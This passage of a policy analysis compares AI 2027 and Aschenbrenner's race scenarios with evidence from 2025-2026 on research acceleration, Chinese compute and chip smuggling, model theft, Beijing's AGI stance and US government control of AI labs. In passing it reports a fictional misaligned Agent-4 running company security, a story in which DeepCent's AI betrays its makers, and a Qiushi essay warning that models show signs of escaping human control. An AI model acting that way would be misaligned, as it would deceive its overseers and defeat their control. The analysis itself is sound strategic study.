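The same bottleneck appears in *AI 2027*, where AI labour equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, raises the multiplier for algorithmic progress only to 4. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 figure covers all progress, so it isn't directly comparable with the scenario's multiplier. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a pace less than a 4 percent chance by November 2026. They now expect AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027.

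Anthropic's acceleration may have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, possibly because it adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures showed none. METR itself thinks other factors probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI sustains the pace now, but the public evidence isn't enough to settle that.

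OpenAI's data show a sharper break. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from the results for 13 models that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

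Much of the break may be due to slow progress before it. On his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer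 output. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but only weak evidence that AI is the reason.

A test of original research gave a much lower result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. The results are early and cover a single human method.

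A company can double its pace of research with AI that fails this test, because most of the work is writing code, running experiments and reading the results. *AI 2027* follows the same order, with automated coding bringing a multiplier of 4 and higher multipliers coming only when AI also acquires good judgement about what to try. Measurements so far fit the small multipliers in the upper rows of the table. Nobody has observed a multiplier of 10, let alone 50, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

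Some algorithms help only when a company trains on a very large scale, which could slow an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Progress credited to better algorithms may partly come from greater computing power, in which case researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have less to gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this slows the explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much.

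### Whether the leader stays ahead

A faster pace in one company or country doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, because rivals can make the same jump. If nostalgebraist is right, this has already happened in the AI industry. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and it pulled ahead of its competitors, but Anthropic's doubled a year later and it caught up. OpenAI's advantage came from a method that others could learn, and it didn't compound quickly enough to put OpenAI out of their reach.

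In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that many earlier gains were open to everyone. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Leading companies now keep more of their work secret, so a future lead might last longer. If important algorithms work only at scale, a rival with few chips would also gain less from learning them, which would help the leader in *AI 2027*.

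*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would require a breakthrough the leader could defend. This judgement relies on growing scepticism about rapid self-improvement, which the 2026 measurements make harder to maintain. A breakthrough would still be hard to defend, however, because rivals would have good reason to steal a discovery that doubled the pace of research. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself until it becomes lasting dominance, as opposed to a temporary head start. The race scenarios seldom specify which of the two their leader has.

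China might also turn out to be the leader. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in August 2026, considers how either government could gain or lose power as AGI develops. Its author, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough even though American models were months ahead. If it did, an American strategy based on the idea that small leads are decisive would give Washington the same fears that the stories attribute to Beijing.

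### From software to military dominance

In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder by August 2027 whether a six-month AI lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. Chinese leaders likewise conclude that small differences in AI could be decisive. Cyberattack is the quickest way to use a software lead because it requires no new factories. Most other routes to dominance require factories, or at least new weapons and soldiers trained to use them.

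Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new method takes time to become useful products, and that those products spread through society only as quickly as organisations can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. An intelligence explosion could begin inside one company without waiting for other organisations to change, so the argument is weaker against a sharp speed-up in research than against the claim that such research would quickly produce military strength. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote an article with several members of the *AI 2027* team, in which both groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon.

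The Gulf War supports the sceptics more than Aschenbrenner allows. The coalition had spent years buying its precision weapons and stealth aircraft and training crews before it fought. A country that had only the designs in January 1991 would have gained little from them. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would also speed up industry, with robots building more robots, but this would take longer than a two-month lead unless the factories already existed. Unlike China, Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

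A disarming attack on a nuclear power has to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better guidance and sensors were already making this easier. AI could help further by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar. But suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being destroyed. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 percent (0.99^100), so at least one probably survives. Even at 99.9 percent each, there is a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances are not independent, because a single flaw in the attacker's tracking system could save many launchers at once.

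Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubt that AI will remove this risk soon. Submarines are hard to find in a noisy and largely opaque ocean, and a defender can add decoys, jam sensors or move its launchers more often. An attacker would also have to risk its own cities on a plan it could never rehearse against the real enemy. Aschenbrenner could reply that these are the limits of known technology and that superintelligence might find ways around them. Nobody can rule that out, but a country with a lead of months would have to discover the new methods, build the equipment in quantity and be sure that it worked before its rival caught up.

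The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* attributes the belief in one decisive race to the memory of the atomic bomb and the space race. The belief can drive events even if it is wrong, because a government that fears being disarmed in a year has reason to act now, and its rival can't easily prove that it couldn't do it. For the scenarios to work, the two governments need only think that a lead of months might be decisive. The scenarios separately assume that China would see the race that way and that it could stay close enough to matter.

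## What the stories assume about China

A lead of a few months worries both governments only if China is close behind. In *AI 2027*, China has few chips but keeps up through capable engineers and one large theft, and its leaders commit to the race late. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the story's estimate of China's chip supply. But there is no publicly confirmed theft on that scale, and little in Beijing's conduct suggests that it has staked everything on AGI.

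### Chips, smuggling and electricity

In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. It smuggles in banned chips made in Taiwan, buys older ones and makes its own, which are about three years behind. By August 2027 its share falls to 10 percent, while American companies have 70 percent. The real figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

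Other ways of counting put China's share of the world's AI compute between 5 and 12 percent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that leaves out smuggled chips, which probably add another 3 percent. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow, though Washington could cut off that access in a crisis. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents that includes access to Western clouds. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.) A second analyst, who worked from the demand for computing and relied more on guesswork, got 2.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so 2.7 million would be roughly 12 percent.

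Smuggling is the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Epoch AI blended two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then corrected for false allegations and failed shipments, and assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave 700,000.

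Customs records offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

China's own chips are about as far behind as the story assumes. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, fills its newest data centres with the Ascend 910C. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate the chip at 0.76 of an H100, an American chip from 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply performance by output and find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory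 chips, Huawei's output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can overstate their strength, because export controls keep that market small and Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers together have more than half the market.

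Aschenbrenner worried that China would catch up by building data centres faster than America could, as he expected it to do because it adds power stations so quickly. China has plenty of electricity but lacks the chips to use it. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, by counting the cooling units in satellite images and working out how much computing equipment they could cool. They estimate that it runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

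US trade policy has diverged from *AI 2027*, in which Washington keeps tightening its export controls. American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the records don't confirm any deliveries. Beijing has been more reluctant. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile equals nearly a third of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

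American policy could still move back towards what the stories assume. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between giving up export controls in a deal with China and enforcing them much more strictly. It calls a middle path more likely than either.

### The model gap and the Centralized Development Zone

In the story, DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that real Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Chinese companies have since done well in public rankings. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (an essay on AI's development and world order), 周 (2026) notes that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, came fourth among 189 models in tests by Artificial Analysis,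 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. 周 concludes that the gap keeps narrowing.

Rankings cover only the models that companies let others test. In the story, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2 at full strength, so a public ranking in early 2027 would make DeepCent look closer to OpenBrain than it was. Real rankings could mislead in the same way when a company uses its best model internally first. A lag of around half a year still seems a fair estimate for released models, but it is uncertain for the models that would drive an intelligence explosion.

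In the story, China makes up for its shortage of chips by pooling them. The government merges the country's AI work around DeepCent and builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and secure housing where the researchers will eventually live. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there, and by February 2027 the zone has 40 percent of the country's AI compute. The scenario calls centralisation China's only advantage.

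Nothing like this is visible in the real China. Horinger has about 4 percent of the compute China had at the end of 2025. Transformer reported in 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to pool compute, although any serious state drive for AGI would need one. Effort is also spread across nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

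How China's compute is divided among its companies matters more to the plot than whether the country's share is 10 percent or 12. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute in August 2027, and DeepCent has almost all of China's 10 percent. If the leading Chinese company had only a fifth of the national total, it would have 2 percent of the world's compute. It would also struggle to buy enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. A government could order a merger quickly, but moving the chips and connecting them at one site would take much longer and would probably be visible by satellite.

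### The theft of Agent-2 and real copying

In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence officers believe they may get only one chance to steal a model's weights. In mid-2026 China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly half, and waiting for a better model while OpenBrain improves its security. They wait, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of algorithmic research. OpenBrain detects the theft at once. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team and authorises retaliatory cyberattacks.

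The theft doesn't put China ahead. By August DeepCent is running and improving Agent-2 but is still slower than OpenBrain, and American investigators have caught the last Chinese spy. The theft has a larger effect on the Americans, because it helps to cut DeepCent's lag from six months to two, and with so short a lead OpenBrain's leaders are afraid to pause and examine Agent-4. With a six-month lead they could have tested the system for some time and still been ahead.

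Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories were handing China their secrets "on a silver platter". In the short run, he worried more about the theft of algorithms than of model weights, because a better algorithm can substitute for many more chips and an employee can leave with it in his head. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, published a year later, Chinese spies collect OpenBrain's research secrets for years before they steal the weights, because secrets are easier to take and their loss is harder to notice.

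The best-documented real case involves secrets of this kind. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with Chinese technology companies, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train its models. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions, though the company believed he was a private individual.

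Model weights have also leaked, but not through any known state operation. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023 soon after the company shared it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. No government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading American model. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the thief would keep the theft secret and the victim might prefer to do the same.

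Chinese companies can copy models more cheaply through distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of something similar a year earlier. DeepSeek denied that its R1 reasoning model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used in training probably included text from other companies' models.

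Distillation could not replace theft in the story, because it requires access to the stronger model and produces only an imitation of its behaviour. Chinese companies could have distilled Agent-1, which OpenBrain sells, but not Agent-2, which it does not release. If American companies began to withhold their best systems for long periods, China would lose its easiest way of keeping up and have more to gain from stealing weights.

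The United States can copy some Chinese models without spying. As 周 points out, the weights of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, three of China's strongest models, are free to download. If Chinese leaders regarded each new model as a possible route to world dominance, they would probably not let their companies give the weights away.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Chinese leader in *AI 2027* prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026 hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore AGI, and he commits the state to developing it. A year later China is losing the race, which gives it an interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

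Transformer, drawing on a paper critical of the race narrative, argues that China's real leadership has different priorities. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies over decades. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which implies wide use rather than a single breakthrough.

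Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this approach also suits China's strengths. The country has a strong industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors, but too few advanced chips to rely on scale alone. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that scale is the right path. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

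The evidence that China does take AGI seriously comes mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds more recent statements about self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but have not yet thought much about superintelligence. Officials have also begun to discuss self-improvement, and Thorbecke notes that Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

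None of this rules out a late awakening, because Chinese policy beforehand would look much as it has so far. In the story, too, Beijing cares mainly about manufacturing until the middle of 2026. Observers can test the predicted date and form of the change, and by the end of 2026 China had neither merged its companies nor gathered its chips.

The H200s in Hong Kong are perhaps the best single clue to how long China expects the contest to last. China may be holding them back to protect Huawei's sales and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington controls. That makes sense if it expects a contest of ten or twenty years, but a government that expected the contest to end in 2027 would want every chip it could get.

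### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning about AI. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. It calls for firm red lines and constant human control of AI.

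jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Other readings are milder. Some Chinese readers take the word for "explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The worry itself was not new in Beijing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers two months earlier as already preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were warning about.

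The warning takes up a couple of sentences in a long article. Most of the rest deals with slow international rule-making, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. 青原 also wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not propose slowing development. 青原 recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rivalry between blocs rules out a broad agreement for now.

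The essay matters to the scenarios mainly because it gives China a second motive for wanting limits, the fear of losing control. In *AI 2027* Beijing seeks a treaty because it is losing, and a country with that motive might drop the idea once it caught up. Fear of losing control would persist whoever was ahead. But a country can have that fear and still race, just as American companies warn of catastrophe while building the systems they warn about. The essay is good evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's main journal, but it is little help in predicting what Xi Jinping would do if he believed one had begun.

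### How Chinese readers met *AI 2027*

Four of nine early Chinese reports on the scenario left out the race with America almost completely. Researchers analysed the nine, which were articles, videos, blog posts and one long forum thread, after searching Chinese platforms in the days following the scenario's release in April 2025. An article that ran on Sina Finance, a large financial news site, and on The Paper, a news outlet in Shanghai, printed a timeline of the story with no events involving China. The uploader of a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander included only the first four parts, which end before the discussion of China.

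Writers with smaller audiences wrote more freely. One blogger called the scenario "a science fiction article" and then retold it faithfully, including the theft and Taiwan. Another referred to China by a nickname, "East Big", and described how DeepCent's AI betrays its makers. A third, on Tencent News, cut most of the politics but joked about the chapter in which China wakes up in 2026, asking whether it hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule.

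The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario drew more than 155,000 views. Many contributors objected that it cast China as the villain, and some suspected an attempt to influence American policy. Others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction. One reader took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. A few urged their government to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

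The researchers couldn't tell whether authors, editors or officials had made the cuts. The scenario's website stayed open to readers in China without special software, even though one of its endings includes the fall of the Communist Party, so the cuts were probably the authors' own. Most of the items had tiny audiences, and censors care most about material that might mobilise large numbers of people. The researchers suggested watching whether Beijing began to block foreign forecasts of this kind or issued an official line on AGI, since either might be an early sign that its leaders had started to treat the subject as a matter of national security.

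## Governments take over the leading AI companies

In *AI 2027*, China's leader merges the country's AI companies by decree, while the US government has to win control over private firms that can sue it, lobby it and warn that their best people will leave. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to take control in one large mobilisation, whereas officials in *AI 2027* do so by amending a contract several times. In both accounts, the US government acts largely to stop China from getting the technology, but critics argue that a takeover would alarm Beijing more than anything the companies do on their own.

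### Aschenbrenner's Project

In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, officials in Washington become alarmed in 2026 or 2027 after frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies. The leading companies then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress spends trillions on chips and power, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built in record time. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029 and produces superintelligence by 2030.

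He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers directly, though he doesn't rule it out. The companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Either arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but never own a finished one. Civilian products would follow once the danger had passed, much as Boeing drew on its bombers to build the 707 airliner.

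Allies join in two tiers. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies pool their talent and chips with the United States, as Churchill and Roosevelt pooled nuclear research under a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943. Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition won't use it to attack them. In return they give up their own superintelligence projects, a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

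Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify all this. To withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, he argues, a company would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on its researchers' freedom to leave, and help from the intelligence agencies. He also worries that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test, probably meaning the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, whereas governments have kept control of armies through courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. A single project could also use part of its lead to work on safety, which competing companies would be afraid to do. Finally, he argues that only a state could defend the data centres, rebuild its forces around superintelligence and deter or shut down dangerous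 projects elsewhere.

He bases the speed of the change on the American response to Covid in the spring of 2020. In late February few American officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project also started late. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored its report for months. The full effort began only that December.

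Both precedents involve a shock that nobody could deny. Hospitals were filling up in March 2020, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. An intelligence explosion inside a company's data centres might cause no visible harm until it was nearly over, so his timetable depends on one of the frightening demonstrations coming early enough. He presents the takeover mainly as a forecast, and admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

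### A takeover by contract

In *AI 2027*, the US government increases its control over OpenBrain in steps, mostly by changing the company's contract with the Defense Department. Nobody announces a national project.

| Date in the story | What the government does | What prompts it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Buys more cyber, data analysis and research work from OpenBrain | AI is becoming useful to the military |
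| February 2027 | Adds security requirements, then puts military and intelligence staff on the security team | Agent-2's hacking ability, then its theft |
| May 2027 | Requires security clearances within two months | Officials agree that AGI is near |
| August 2027 | Wiretaps employees and plans to seize other companies' data centres | AI now dominates AI research |
| October 2027 | Sets up a joint Oversight Committee | A leaked memo on Agent-4's misalignment |

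In AI 2027, someone raises the idea of nationalisation in February, but the president's advisers from the technology industry reply that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." When security clearances are introduced, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect politics, as well as employees who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears will talk to the press. It therefore loses some of the people most likely to notice a dangerous model. A spy who isn't Chinese remains at the company until wiretaps catch him or her in August.

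In *AI 2027*, the most drastic step begins as a contingency plan in August. If America's lead were threatened, the White House could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. The competitors now hold 50 percent between them, so they would lose three-fifths of their compute. OpenBrain would go from twice DeepCent's compute to five times as much. The president carries out the plan in the ending where OpenBrain slows down.

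The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private industry for national defence. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested more ordinary uses, such as giving data-centre builders priority for gas turbines and transformers. The original law also let presidents requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Taking a company's data centres would probably require a broad reading of the remaining power to allocate materials and facilities, and the owners would probably sue.

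By October in *AI 2027*, the White House wants to replace OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after staff protest. Company leaders and government officials both sit on the Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has neither the clear chain of command nor the democratic coalition that Aschenbrenner describes. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government isn't told about models used only inside the company.

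The gradual route is more plausible because no step needs a new law or a national consensus. But it brings the government in too late, which is what Aschenbrenner most wanted to avoid. By the time officials join the company's management, China has stolen Agent-2, and Agent-4, which may be misaligned, is running the company's cybersecurity.

### Why a takeover alarms the rival

A foreign government can believe that private AI companies are mainly chasing profits, but that is harder to believe of a state project. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Everyone they consulted on the question agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. Spreading it over several US states wouldn't help, because intelligence specialists thought the links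 between the sites would be too vulnerable. Harris and Harris expect China to speed up its own work and obstruct the American project, for instance by quietly delaying shipments of generators and transformers.

A merger would also make AI development more vulnerable to attack. Companies with data centres in many states can lose one and carry on, but if tight security forces the work into a single compound, one successful attack could stop it. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. *AI 2027*'s seizure plan would be less risky in this respect, since it changes who uses the data centres but leaves them where they are.

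Secrecy could do more damage than either, because it would leave China guessing how advanced the best American models are. Foreign governments can test a model that a company sells. If the best models stay inside a secure project, China can still measure the data centers from space but can't see what is running in them, and cautious military planners tend to guess high. In *AI 2027*, the secrecy begins before the state takes over, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2.

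Harris and Harris reply that sabotage is just as likely if development stays private. They also doubt that China could push much harder than it already does, but later events suggest it could. By late 2026 China had not pooled its companies' chips and was letting Nvidia processors pile up in Hong Kong. An openly declared American project might persuade its leaders to do more.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how merging Western projects would affect the race with China in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Pooling Western chips could calm the race if it gave the United States a long enough lead to slow down later. But China might centralise too, perhaps faster, and bureaucracy in the American project might cancel some of the gain from pooling. A government that had told voters it had to beat China would also find it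 politically hard to stop for safety tests, however large its lead. Forethought couldn't tell what the net effect would be.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the race advocates' premises but argues that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, the paper argues that China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

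They find three ways the United States could avoid that danger, and each has a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the project has no purpose. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race is so close that the Americans have no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because keeping Chinese spies out gives China more reason to use force, while letting them in means the project helps its rival.

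The first of these arguments is the weakest. Washington might want a head start before China grasps the stakes, and Beijing's policies suggest that it has not grasped them yet. But the United States would have to keep the project secret to keep that head start, and Harris and Harris found nobody who thought that was possible.

Even a state that understood the danger might race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, racing looks safer, although it means accepting a one-in-ten risk of extinction. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, more than 30,000 times lower.

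Katzke and Futerman's way out is for each side to trust that the other is holding back. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then

value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even weak evidence of the other side's restraint is enough.

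The result depends on the low value, 2, that Katzke and Futerman give to winning alone. They chose it because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other wouldn't race before choosing not to race itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably give it a high value. The dispute over a national project is therefore largely about how good victory would be, which game theory can't determine.

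Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar verdict by describing a hypothetical government project. The government would use the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them inevitably Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to missiles. The plan assumes that China would wait passively to be dominated, or for the Americans to lose control of their AI. Their diagram of possible outcomes treats extreme escalation as typical. In one branch, China fails to sabotage the project, the Americans keep control and no superweapon results, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The diagram doesn't give probabilities for these outcomes.

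### Who would command it

Critics also fear what a successful project would do to the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to defeat any foreign army would give the few people who control it the same advantage over other Americans. Aschenbrenner relies on checks that have restrained governments for centuries, such as generals refusing illegal orders. But those checks work because a ruler needs many people to cooperate, and superintelligence could replace those people. Someone would then have to build an AI that refuses illegal orders, and a secret crash programme leaves little time to decide what it should refuse and little room for public debate.

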